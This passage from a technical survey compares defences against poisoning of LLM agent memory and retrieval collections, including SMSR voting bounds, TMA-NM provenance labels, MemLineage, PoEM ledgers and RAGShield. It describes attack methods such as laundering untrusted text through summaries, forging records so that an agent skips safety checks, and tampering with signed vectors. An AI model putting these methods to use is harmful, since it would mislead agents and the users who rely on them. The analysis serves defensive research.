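The right-hand side is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the two kinds of text differ statistically. If forged invoices read exactly like genuine ones, the distance is 0, and the system accepts both equally often. A better model or prompt cannot change this, so the system needs evidence from outside the text to do better. The result is consistent with Dash and colleagues' finding that the best detector caught fewer than half of the false notes that read like ordinary facts.

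### Drawing entries at random and taking a vote

A tag doesn't stop the hostile user, because the agent saves and tags that user's entries itself. SMSR's second component is meant to limit how much a few such entries can affect the answer. The program retrieves the m closest entries with valid tags, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from those. It repeats this n times with fresh draws. A second model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

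Sharma's main setting has 20 candidates, 5 entries per draw and 5 draws. If one of the 20 candidates is hostile, the chance that a draw misses it is

C(19,5) / C(20,5) = 15/20 = 0.75

Each draw therefore contains the hostile entry with probability 0.25. The bound assumes the worst, namely that the model gives the malicious answer every time it sees the entry. The attacker then needs at least three of the five draws:

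δ = 10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.104

So one hostile entry wins the vote at most 10.4% of the time. With two hostile entries, the share of draws that contain neither falls to (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.55, and the bound rises to 40.2%.

| Hostile entries among the candidates | Clean draws, 20 candidates | Bound on attack success, 20 candidates | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% |
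|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% | 57 |

Extra draws reduce the bound only when most draws contain no hostile entries. With one hostile entry, increasing the draws from five to seven reduces the bound to 7.1%. With three, most draws contain at least one hostile entry, so extra draws raise the bound.

An operator can use these figures only if they know a cap on the number of hostile entries. Sharma suggests enforcing a cap by limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. Both are sensible, but an attacker with several accounts gets a separate write limit for each. The mathematics doesn't involve tags, but they matter because they force every attacker to write through the agent, where the operator can count entries.

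The vote uses labels because an attacker can easily win a vote on exact wording. Malicious answers repeat the same false figure, while honest answers contain many different wordings of "I don't know", which splits the honest vote. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 14 when the program compared wording and in 2 when it compared labels on the same answers.

The labels also create problems. In Sharma's algorithm, the judge receives only the question and the answer, which isn't enough to tell whether a company's expense limit is really 50,000 dollars. A judge with enough information to tell could throw out every malicious answer without a vote. The algorithm also has no rule for ties. If two answers are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the bound holds only if the system doesn't pick the malicious label.

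Random draws dilute genuine entries as well. If only one of 20 candidates contains the correct expense limit, it appears in a quarter of the draws, and the vote will usually return "neither". A low attack success rate in this setting therefore doesn't mean users get correct answers.

### The SMSR trials

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agent and judge. Without a defence, entries an outsider added to the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Checking tags reduced this to 0%, even for entries written to pass a conventional filter, which had stopped none of them. The program drops untagged entries before the model sees them, so the 0% mainly confirms that the code works as designed.

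With tags alone, hostile entries that the agent had tagged still succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. With sampling and voting, a single hostile entry in a store with 20 genuine ones succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, below the bound of 10.4%. The undefended figure comes from a store with ten genuine memories, so the larger store may account for some of the drop.

In the smaller store, where the vote had 11 candidates, one hostile entry succeeded in 37.8% of trials, below the bound of 41.5%. Reworded hostile entries slightly exceeded the bound, succeeding in 43.1% of trials with one entry (bound 41.5%), 83.1% with two (bound 81.2%) and 96.2% with three (bound 94.5%). Chance or ties that went to the attacker could explain these small excesses.

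In a more realistic experiment, the attacker used only ordinary conversation, and the agent itself saved and tagged the false claim. The entry reached the candidates in every trial. The attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials without a defence, and in 5.3% with SMSR. This is better evidence than the trials with planted entries because it includes the step at which the agent may reject the claim, as it did in three of the 15 scenarios with no defence in place.

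Sharma also compared SMSR with a version of A-MemGuard, a defence that answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. This version allowed 3.8% of attacks, against 8.0% for SMSR. Sharma calls the results comparable because their confidence intervals overlap. But they overlap only from 5.8% to 6.0%, and if the trials are independent, a standard test of the two rates favours A-MemGuard. SMSR's advantage is its bound, which A-MemGuard lacks. A-MemGuard probably also rejects many true memories in this setting, since a model without memory has no information about an invented company.

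SMSR needs ten model calls for each question instead of one. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma asked 80 such questions across four configurations, so if the split was even, each configuration got 20 and the drop is one question. That test also used the smaller store, where each genuine entry appears in about half of the draws.

Changing the key K invalidates every older memory, and Sharma recommends a change every 30 to 90 days. An agent whose operator followed this advice strictly would lose all its memories several times a year. The operator could instead check old entries with the old key and tag them again with the new one, much as a DNS zone keeps both keys in use during a rollover. This would be unsafe if the old key had been stolen, because forged entries would also pass the check and get new tags.

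*Proof-of-Execution Memory* includes an outside test of SMSR's tagging without the sampling and voting. A hijacked plugin planted notes that a required safety check had already taken place. With a signature check modelled on SMSR's, the agent skipped the safety check in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% on Llama-3.1-8B, practically the same rates as with no defence.

### How a note loses its untrusted origin

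SMSR's tag shows that the memory program stored an entry. It makes no distinction between a note that the user dictated and one that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's web page. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, makes this distinction the basis of a defence, and describes three ways in which laundering can erase it:

- The agent summarises untrusted text in its own words, so the result looks like the agent's own note.
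- A trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied, and the agent treats it as the tool's own.
- Several planted items repeat the same claim and appear to confirm one another.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often summarising has this effect. They had language models turn untrusted text into short memories, using a prompt that asked for useful notes and didn't mention sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. A more careful prompt might lower these rates, but an operator would still rely on the model to keep the origin in the text.

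### Authority that depends on origin

TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable) stores the origin of each memory item separately from its text. When the agent saves an item, a separate program, the monitor, labels it by the channel it arrived through. Items from the user or an approved tool have the authority to support an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Outside content has no authority to trigger an action, but the agent may still mention it to the user along with its origin.

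Anything the agent derives from an untrusted source is also untrusted. If the agent summarises an untrusted web page, the summary is untrusted, however harmless it sounds. The same applies to the output of an approved tool that works on untrusted input. The monitor checks only the tool's input, so it doesn't need to track what happens inside the tool. This can mark clean output as untrusted, but it avoids having to guess which parts of the input the tool used.

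Suppose an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent saves the number in a summary. A month later it proposes a payment to that account. The monitor finds that the number came from an untrusted item and checks whether at least two independent trusted parties confirm it, for example the company's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service. If they do, the payment goes ahead. More emails with the same number would not count as confirmation. Without the required confirmation, the monitor asks the user for approval, which is valid only once and only for this tool, account and amount.

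Louck uses cryptography mainly outside the memory itself. Signed tool responses and authenticated connections show which channel an item came through, and a hash chain reveals later changes to the monitor's log. Louck's model assumes that the attacker can't alter the labels. In practice, an operator could include each label in the data that an SMSR-style tag covers, so that an outsider with access to the database couldn't change "untrusted" to "trusted" without invalidating the tag.

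### Three theorems about a small model

Louck orders the labels from untrusted through agent to trusted, and treats a defence D as a rule that assigns one of them to each item x. D is malleable if some laundering step τ raises the label without real consent:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck formally modeled the agent's cycle of saving, retrieving and acting, and used the model checker TLC to search every state the model can reach. The security property is that no untrusted item causes a consequential action unless enough independent trusted parties confirm the item or the user freshly approves that action.

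- T1 says that a defence which decides from content, or from a record of derivation that laundering can break, is malleable and violates the property. TLC found a short example, in which the agent stores untrusted text, rewords it and acts on it.
- T2 says that the model needs origin labels fixed at the time of writing. With this mechanism switched off, TLC again found a violation.
- T3 says that origin labels together with the confirmation rule are sufficient. TLC found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

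The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. To go beyond this size, Louck used TLC to check that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, and argued by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. Louck leaves a complete machine-checked proof for any size to future work. Louck also ran the actual monitor through 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming parties and found no violations.

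T1 is overstated for the same reason as Sharma's theorem. A defence that refuses every action arguably decides from content, and it is perfectly safe. T2 shows only that this design fails without its labels. An agent that asked its user to approve every payment would satisfy the security property without labels, though it would constantly interrupt the user.

T3 is sound but less surprising than it looks. The model allows the agent to act only if the security property holds, so an action that violates the property can't occur. The search adds assurance that no other step, such as rewording a note, gets around this condition, but it covers only steps in the model.

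### The benchmark on eight models

Louck tested TMA-NM against four alternatives on eight models from six companies. The tasks included making payments, changing settings and sending data. Content scoring checks whether an item looks harmless or whether several items agree. The lineage defence, modelled on a system called MemLineage, follows records of how items were derived. Capability tracking follows trusted and untrusted data within one session, as CaMeL and Fides do. The laundering figures are averages across the three kinds.

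| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Capability tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts for the direct attack and for each kind of laundering. It also blocked every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside information unless the user approved it. How often this would happen in ordinary work is unknown, because Louck didn't measure how often two independent confirmations are available. Users who have to approve many payments may stop reading the requests.

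The result held in several further tests. Louck reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence, and TMA-NM stopped all 1,152 attempts. On Mem0, poisoning succeeded in half of 96 undefended trials and in none with the monitor. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the labels survived because the monitor keeps its own record.

Louck built the benchmark, the defence and the competing defences, which matters most for the competing defences' results. The lineage defence treats an item as trusted when its origin is unclear. A stricter version that refused such items completely stopped laundering by summary, but it still let through 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool and blocked legitimate actions whose origin was unclear. The capability defence treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, which guarantees that it fails. Jiang, Bai and colleagues,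 who developed a defence of their own, object in *PerMIT* (2026) that this result applies only to Louck's configuration and doesn't show that every use of CaMeL or Fides would fail.

The benchmark also gives TMA-NM correct labels. Once an item is labeled correctly, the rules require the monitor to refuse the action, so the 0% result is guaranteed. In a real agent, the monitor also has to identify which stored item the model took an account number from. Louck used text matching for this in a supporting study and concedes that an attacker could evade it. An agent may also combine several fragments into a value in its own reasoning, which the monitor doesn't track.

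### When the labels are wrong

All of TMA-NM's guarantees depend on the monitor correctly identifying the channel each item came through. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found that every one stored the model's summary of the earlier session as a user message. A monitor that took its labels from these message types would give the user's full authority to a summary of a stranger's document.

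A further test examined the consequences using Progent, a program that works out from the user's request what the agent may do. The user gave a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice stated a different account number as plain information. After a compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the resulting summary, it permitted payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and in 59% with another. It never permitted that payment when it worked from the user's own words.

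The experiment shows that a protective program can follow its rules and still allow the wrong payment because of one incorrect label. It doesn't show that either coding agent would pay an attacker as sold, because neither comes with Progent, which Fei and colleagues had changed to write new permissions for each request. Since 15 October 2026, Codex's own reviewing program has attributed such summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

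A correct channel label also does not help when a trusted source is compromised. Louck tested this on three models by having trusted parties vouch for the attacker's value. When the monitor required two parties to vouch for a value, one compromised party was never enough for the attack to succeed. Two compromised parties from separate organisations let it succeed in 67% of trials. Two that shared an upstream data source were just as harmful when the monitor only counted parties, but harmless when it accounted for the shared source. Requiring two parties is still stronger protection than a DNSSEC-signed domain has, because an intruder who hijacks one registrar account can install a new key for the domain.

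Both defences also need secrets that the agent can't reach. An attacker who obtains SMSR's key can tag any entry, and one who can impersonate an approved tool can get false data labelled as trusted. This is a danger for agents that run code on the machine that stores the keys. Fei and colleagues recommend isolating the programs that tag and check messages from the agent on such machines.

### Correct origin and safe behaviour

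A proof of correct origin establishes that a note came from the source named on its label and that nobody raised its authority along the way, but this isn't enough to ensure safe behaviour. Louck's property adds some protection by blocking actions based on untrusted values, but it doesn't stop untrusted notes from biasing the agent's answers. A user who acts on bad advice can lose money without any payment passing through the monitor.

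PerMIT, published in October 2026, goes further in restricting what the agent sees. The protected agent receives untrusted text only as a sealed reference, and a separate reader without tools searches the contents. Jiang and colleagues proved that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it, character for character, for that tool. They used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the core of the single-user proof, which covers sessions of any length. They state that trust in their system means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness.

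In PerMIT, once a user has approved an account number for the payment tool, the agent may later use it for a different purpose without asking. In Louck's TMA-NM, each approval covers a single action. PerMIT therefore interrupts the user less often, but TMA-NM leaves less room for an old approval to cause harm. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong action could do. Jiang and colleagues add that a proof about either model doesn't establish that a working product follows the model.

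*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured the difference between origin and behaviour more directly. A checking program outside the model rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted no file outside the limits of its authorisation token. But when a component with a valid token requested deletions within those limits, the agent carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. The checks worked every time, but they could not establish whether anybody wanted those files deleted.

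Memory can go wrong in this way without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, gave agents long office histories in which managers granted, narrowed and withdrew permissions. In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited the permission to lunches. A routine database entry later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent recorded this in memory as a permission, and a later order for refreshments went through.

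When agents updated structured memories step by step, the memories wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, depending on the field of work. In a follow-up test, agents acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. When the faulty memory was replaced with a correct one, agents took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

Cerruti and colleagues also tried a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the right to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate actions the agent carried out also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. This was partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that right. Some false permissions survived because they cited the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed, or omitted that the manager had since withdrawn it.

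## Controlled experiments on signed memory and signed document collections

Signing a note and recording what it came from are separate protections. In *Memlineage* (May 2026), Ouyang and Hou switched them on one at a time in a memory system of the same name to see what each adds.

Every writer in MemLineage, such as the user, the agent or a tool, has its own key pair. When a writer saves an entry, it signs the text together with the time, a trust label and a list of the earlier entries the text drew on. Because the signature covers the label, an intruder in the database can't change the label unnoticed.

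MemLineage also records every entry in an append-only log. The log is a Merkle tree. A program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until a single root hash represents the whole log. To delete an entry, the operator adds a marker to the log and leaves the old hash in place. Anyone who compares the store with the log can therefore see that an entry is missing, which SMSR's separate tags do not reveal.

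Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, a program outside the model checks the memory entries that supplied the action's details. If any of them came from untrusted material, directly or through other entries, the program refuses the action or asks the user. The agent may still use the same entry to answer a question.

### Signatures with and without lineage

Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack against no defence, against signatures with the log, and against the complete system.

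| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log | Lineage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer without a registered key adds a hostile entry | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hostile text arrives through an approved channel, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises hostile text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The middle column is the nearest thing to a test of the remedy Srivastava and He suggested for MemoryGraft, since Ouyang and Hou modelled it on their proposal. It omits one part, the rule that the agent signs a record only after validating the task's result, so the full proposal might do somewhat better.

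The researchers scripted both the attacker and the agent, and the scripted agent acts on any hostile text that reaches it. They repeated the test 1,000 times and got identical results, as expected from a fixed script. The table therefore shows which mechanism stops which attack, but not how often the attacks would work on a real agent.

### How a label survives rewriting

MemLineage gives each entry a trust label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source). Each link between a new entry c and an earlier entry p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how strongly p influenced c. The operator sets a threshold τ, and the new entry takes the worst label among its strong sources:

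trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

A summary of a stranger's web page therefore gets the label 3 if the link is strong. Ouyang and Hou proved that an untrusted label persists through any number of rewrites as long as every link along the way is above the threshold. The proof is simple, and its practical value depends on how accurate the weights are.

In the simplest setting, the software gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved when it wrote the note. This keeps every label from those sources, but it also marks a note as untrusted when the agent had retrieved an untrusted page without using it. In another setting, a second language model estimates the influence of each source, which marks fewer notes wrongly but can lose a label over several rewrites. If the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈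 0.22 and no longer counts under a threshold of 0.3. The note then has no strong source, so MemLineage treats it as trusted.

That default fails open, so an attacker who can push every estimate below the threshold defeats the lineage check. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and offer a stricter option that treats notes without a strong source as untrusted.

### Small tests with live models

In one live test, an agent summarised a document from an outside vendor and recalled the summary in a later session. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sent an unwanted email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 2 of 10 and 0 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, with or without a defence.

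The researchers also connected MemLineage's gate on sensitive actions to AgentDojo and ran six combinations of a banking task and an attack. The attack succeeded in one of the six without a defence, in one with signatures alone and in none with the gate. When they told the agent to treat records returned by its tools as trustworthy instructions, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and with signatures alone, but the gate stopped all six.

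These runs are the paper's best live evidence that signatures add nothing once hostile text arrives through an approved channel. They provide less evidence about lineage, because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions and the test software identified the trusted bill for the gate.

Blocking an attack also did not complete the user's task. With a gate that refused suspicious payments, the more easily misled agent completed two of the six tasks, the same number as with no defence. It completed four when the gate instead replaced the attacker's account number with the one from the trusted bill. This substitution works only if the system holds a trusted value.

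In the scripted tests, withholding all memories stopped every attack but also blocked all four harmless uses of memory, which MemLineage allowed. Verifying an entry took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so speed was not a problem.

### The dispute over lost links

Lineage did much worse in Louck's benchmark for TMA-NM. Laundering succeeded in 47% of attempts against a defence modelled on MemLineage, which treated items of unclear origin as trusted.

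The two papers agree about the mechanism but, in effect, disagree about how often a source goes unlisted. When Ouyang and Hou tested a case in which the agent saved a derived note without listing its untrusted source, MemLineage allowed the sensitive action. MemLineage's software normally lists everything from the agent's latest retrieval as a source of whatever it saves next, even if the model doesn't mention it. But text from an earlier retrieval, or text that reached the agent some other way, can still go unlisted.

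Under MemLineage's strict setting, the gate blocks any sensitive action based on a note without a listed source. This closed the gap in the scripted test, but it also blocked one of the four harmless uses, where the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email. Louck's stricter lineage defence had the same drawback and still let through most attacks that used a trusted tool. Ouyang and Hou did not test an attack through a trusted tool, so their perfect score doesn't refute that part of Louck's criticism.

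A fair comparison would run both systems on the same agent over many sessions, using MemLineage's published code with automatic listing switched on and attacks that neither team had written. It would count how many notes derived from untrusted text lose their link to it, and how many legitimate actions each system blocks. The mislabelled summaries that Fei and colleagues found in two coding agents suggest that origins get lost in working products, which would harm TMA-NM as well.

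### Signed text with the wrong vectors

A signature can cover an entire document collection and still leave its search results open to manipulation. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (*Signed but Steerable*, 2026) studied offline devices that receive their documents in signed packages. The packages usually include the vectors used for searching, because small devices compute them slowly. On a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer, computing the vectors for 950 passages took about 29 minutes.

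The signature on a package covers the vectors, but it doesn't prove that they were computed from the text. A dishonest publisher, or an intruder in the publisher's systems, can pair harmless text that a reviewer would approve with vectors that make it come up for the wrong questions.

The obvious check is for the device to compute each vector again and compare. Honest results differ slightly between processors, however, so the device has to tolerate a small deviation. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much this tolerance gives away. For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between its vector and that of the right passage, and θ_c the angle to the nearest wrong passage. The margin by which the right passage wins is

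m(q) = θ_c − θ_g

If the device tolerates a deviation of α degrees, a tampered vector can put a wrong passage first whenever m(q) < α. An operator can therefore measure the exposure by computing the margins on untampered data. The researchers did this for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two common encoders.

| Tolerated deviation | Questions exposed, BGE-M3 | Questions exposed, MiniLM |
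|---|---|---|
| 0.04°, the difference measured between two types of processor | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 25.3°, enough for 8-bit arithmetic with MiniLM | 100% | 98.4% |

The last row matters because small devices often use 8-bit arithmetic to save time, which makes honest vectors deviate far more. The researchers measured the 25.3° value only for MiniLM, so the BGE-M3 figure in that row is hypothetical.

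All the percentages describe a worst case. They cover only questions for which an honest search ranks the right passage first, and they assume the attacker knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could redirect 4.5% and 2.3% of questions at a tolerance of 2.6°, and 81.2% and 44.0% at 25.3°. Each figure counts the questions that some tampering could redirect, but a single package might not redirect them all.

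To measure the harm, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a small language model on the Raspberry Pi with 100 questions that it could answer from the collection. They added a note that the requested information was unavailable, with vectors that stayed within the tolerance. At 25.3°, the note reached the model for 94% of the questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39. Refusals rose from 0.13 to 0.50, so the attack mostly stopped the device from answering and hardly increased false answers.

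At 2.6°, the note reached the model for only 2% of the questions, and 74% of the answers were correct. Forcing an unrelated note into the results requires a much larger deviation than swapping two similar passages, so a fairly tight tolerance was enough against this attack, even though it left up to a quarter of the questions open to a subtler attack.

### Checking the vectors exactly

Many databases make the problem worse by compressing their vectors, because an audit must then also tolerate the compression error. With mild compression, 2% to 15% of questions were exposed across five collections, and with the strongest kinds practically all were. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 tampered vectors passed the tolerance check, and 15 of them put the attacker's document first.

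Their solution uses the compression. A compressed vector consists of whole-number codes, each standing for a range of values. The device computes the vector from the text, compresses it in the same way and compares its codes with the publisher's. Small differences between processors matter only when a value lies almost exactly on the boundary between two codes. In that case the device accepts either code but replaces the publisher's with its own, so the publisher has no influence over the stored vector.

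This check accepted every honest vector in samples from three kinds of machine and detected all 60 tampered ones. The device must get the compression table and encoder settings from someone other than the publisher it is checking. The check does not cover the links between neighbouring vectors that many databases build to speed up searching.

A device could instead throw away the supplied vectors and use its own, which gives the same protection but doesn't alert anyone to the tampering. Either way, the device has to encode the whole collection. This took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages with the smaller encoder. Checking eight passages a second while the language model was answering slowed the model by 23% to 31%.

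Both authors work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and develops commercial software in this area. They have published their code and data. The relation between margin and exposure is simple geometry, and anyone can check it on another collection.

The exact check protects the match between text and vector, but the text may still be false. In a test of package updates, the device rejected all 12 attempts to break the rules on signatures, versions and permissions. Its separate screening for false content mishandled one poisoned addition and quarantined a harmless one.

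### Attesting documents like software packages

Software suppliers increasingly attach signed attestations to their packages, stating who built them and how. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applied the idea in April 2026 to the document collections behind government chatbots, which answer questions on subjects such as taxes and benefits. Each document d comes with an attestation

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩, with σ = Sign(private key, h ‖ s ‖ t)

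Here h is the hash of the text, s the source, k the signing key's identifier and t the time. The trust score τ runs from 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material to 1.0 for laws and regulations. The signature doesn't cover this score, so the software must derive it from the source rather than accept the number that arrives with the document.

RAGShield rejects documents whose attestation is missing or invalid. It ranks search results by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a power of the document's trust score, so official texts rank higher. It also compares new documents with the existing collection and flags those that cover the same subject as an official text without matching it, have too few similar documents in the collection, or are unusual for their subject.

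Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 hostile documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Attestation only | Content checks only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
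| Insider with a valid key who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Attestation stopped all outsider attacks but had no effect on insider attacks. The content checks alone stopped every attack in the table, so the experiment doesn't show a measurable benefit from adding signatures to them, although Patil concludes that both layers are necessary. The trust scores had no measurable effect on the search either, since the system scored 0% even when it ignored them. This fits the finding in *Utility Under Attack* that adding provenance to a similarity score didn't help.

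The content checks were probably tested against weak attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time, compared with 97% for the attack by Zou and colleagues. RobustRAG, a rival defence that answers from each passage separately and takes a majority vote, limited attack success to at most 0.5% without using signatures. Patil simulated the rival defences and used a MAC in place of digital signatures, so the comparison is only rough.

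In a different insider attack, the insider changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents, and 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the full system. RAGShield checks attestations when a document enters the collection, and its content checks cover only new documents. Patil suggests storing a hash of each approved document, repeating the check regularly and requiring fresh approval for every change. These measures would help if the approval came from a second person, because an insider who can approve his own edits would get a valid attestation for them.

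The content checks also depend on a mostly clean collection. No attacks succeeded when hostile documents already made up 2% or less of the collection. The attack success rate was 5.7% when they made up 5%, and 12.9% when they made up 10% or more.

Few government documents carry signatures today, and Patil proposes accepting unsigned ones with a lower trust score until more agencies sign. A theorem in the paper is meant to bound the risk during this period. If a fraction p of the collection has valid attestations, the attack success rate against the attestation layer should be at most

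(1 − p) × the rate without a defence

This doesn't follow for a system that still accepts unsigned documents. Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only a few texts. The effect of those texts is not proportional to the unsigned share of the collection, so a collection in which 99% of documents are signed could be almost as vulnerable as one with no signatures. The bound is safe when p = 1 and the system refuses everything unsigned.

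Xu and colleagues cite the RAGShield paper under a different title, one about detecting manipulated numbers, and class it as a defence that acts after retrieval. The two provenance designs in their survey are D-RAG, which uses a blockchain (a ledger that several parties maintain jointly), and Proof-Carrying Answers, which could let a reader check what an answer was based on. In either design, a false document from an approved author would still have a genuine record of origin.

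### Forged records of the agent's own work

An agent's memory may also record what the agent has done, for instance that it has already validated a source of patient data, which lets it skip that step next time. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, studied an attack called FARMA, which plants false records of this kind. The records contain no command, but the agent skips the safety check because its memory indicates that the check is already done.

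On an agent that imports medical records, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It was less effective on a question-answering agent (52%) and a shopping agent (48%), both tested with GPT-4o-mini. Those agents also had access to retrieved passages or product listings when they decided, and Karamchandani and colleagues think this competing evidence made them harder to mislead.

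Source labels did not help because the attacker could write to memory and fill in the labels himself. The false records named the agent as their source and carried the status "verified". A signature would expose such a record if the attacker had access only to the database, but not if he controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory.

Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, a defence that combines source labels and simple filters with a check for wording and structure typical of forged records. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. In a test on the medical agent, removing the source labels had no effect, but removing the wording check returned the success rate to 100%. They also report that the wording check gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the rules and paraphrased the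 records.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* confirms that weakness and proposes a defence, PoEM, that ignores the wording altogether. Whenever the agent really carries out a safety check, the trusted code that performs it adds an entry to a separate ledger:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

The entry contains the action a, its subject x (such as a particular data source) and the step number s. Its tag m also covers the previous tag, so changing an earlier entry breaks the chain. Only the trusted code has the key k. If the agent proposes to skip a check, PoEM looks for an entry with the same action and subject in an intact chain. If there is none, the agent has to perform the check.

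This is close to Srivastava and He's suggestion to sign a record only after the work is done, except that ordinary program code, rather than the model, determines when to write the entry. It also fails safely if someone deletes entries, since a missing entry only makes the agent repeat a check.

The table compares the defences on GPT-4o. A legitimate skip is one for which the agent really had done the check before.

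| Defence | Reworded forgeries that succeeded | Legitimate skips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 67% |
| Detector of unusual records | 85% | 100% |
| Signed records | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the check | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Signatures fail in this test because the attacker is a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory. PoEM's 0% follows from its design, since a false record can't create a ledger entry. It is more informative that PoEM still allowed the legitimate skips, because always repeating the check would be equally secure but would allow none. PoEM has to look for the subject as well as the action. A simplified version that ignored the subject accepted a genuine check of one data source as proof that the agent had checked another.

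The reworded forgeries worked far more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* attributes this to the stronger models' better understanding of what the false records imply, and predicts that the threat will grow as models improve. Three older models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models may also be more cautious. GPT-5.2 refused to act on the hostile summary in the MemLineage test, although that was a different attack.

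PoEM protects only the decisions that an operator has connected to it, so it doesn't stop a false record from leading to some other harmful action. An old check also justifies skipping later checks indefinitely unless the operator adds an expiry date. As specified, the ledger entry doesn't include the check's result, so an operator would need to make sure that a check that ran and failed doesn't count as permission to skip the next one. Looking up an entry among 1,000 took about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth as long as one call to the language model.

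### Attackers with permission to write

The most reliable result in these experiments is that outsiders without an approved key failed, because this follows from the cryptography and depends little on the choice of model or test questions. Signatures did not stop a hijacked plugin, an insider or a hostile summary that the agent had signed itself, and they could not show that a vector matched its text. The defences that stopped these attacks used information that a signature on a single item doesn't contain, such as the item's sources, a recomputed vector or a record of what the agent had done.

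That makes signing a sensible base layer for an agent's memory, as long as the operator doesn't rely on it to stop anyone who is allowed to write to that memory. The benefit of the additional defences is less certain. Their designers ran nearly all the tests, often with scripted agents or correct labels supplied in advance, and nobody has yet combined the defences in one agent.

The experiments also leave out most of what has gone wrong with DNSSEC in practice. None of them measured what happens when an operator replaces a key in a running system or lets signatures expire by mistake. This omission is modest for an agent's own notes but more serious for collections like those Patil has in mind, where dozens of agencies would each have to manage keys and keep their documents verifiable for years.

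## Content credentials and signed web pages in use

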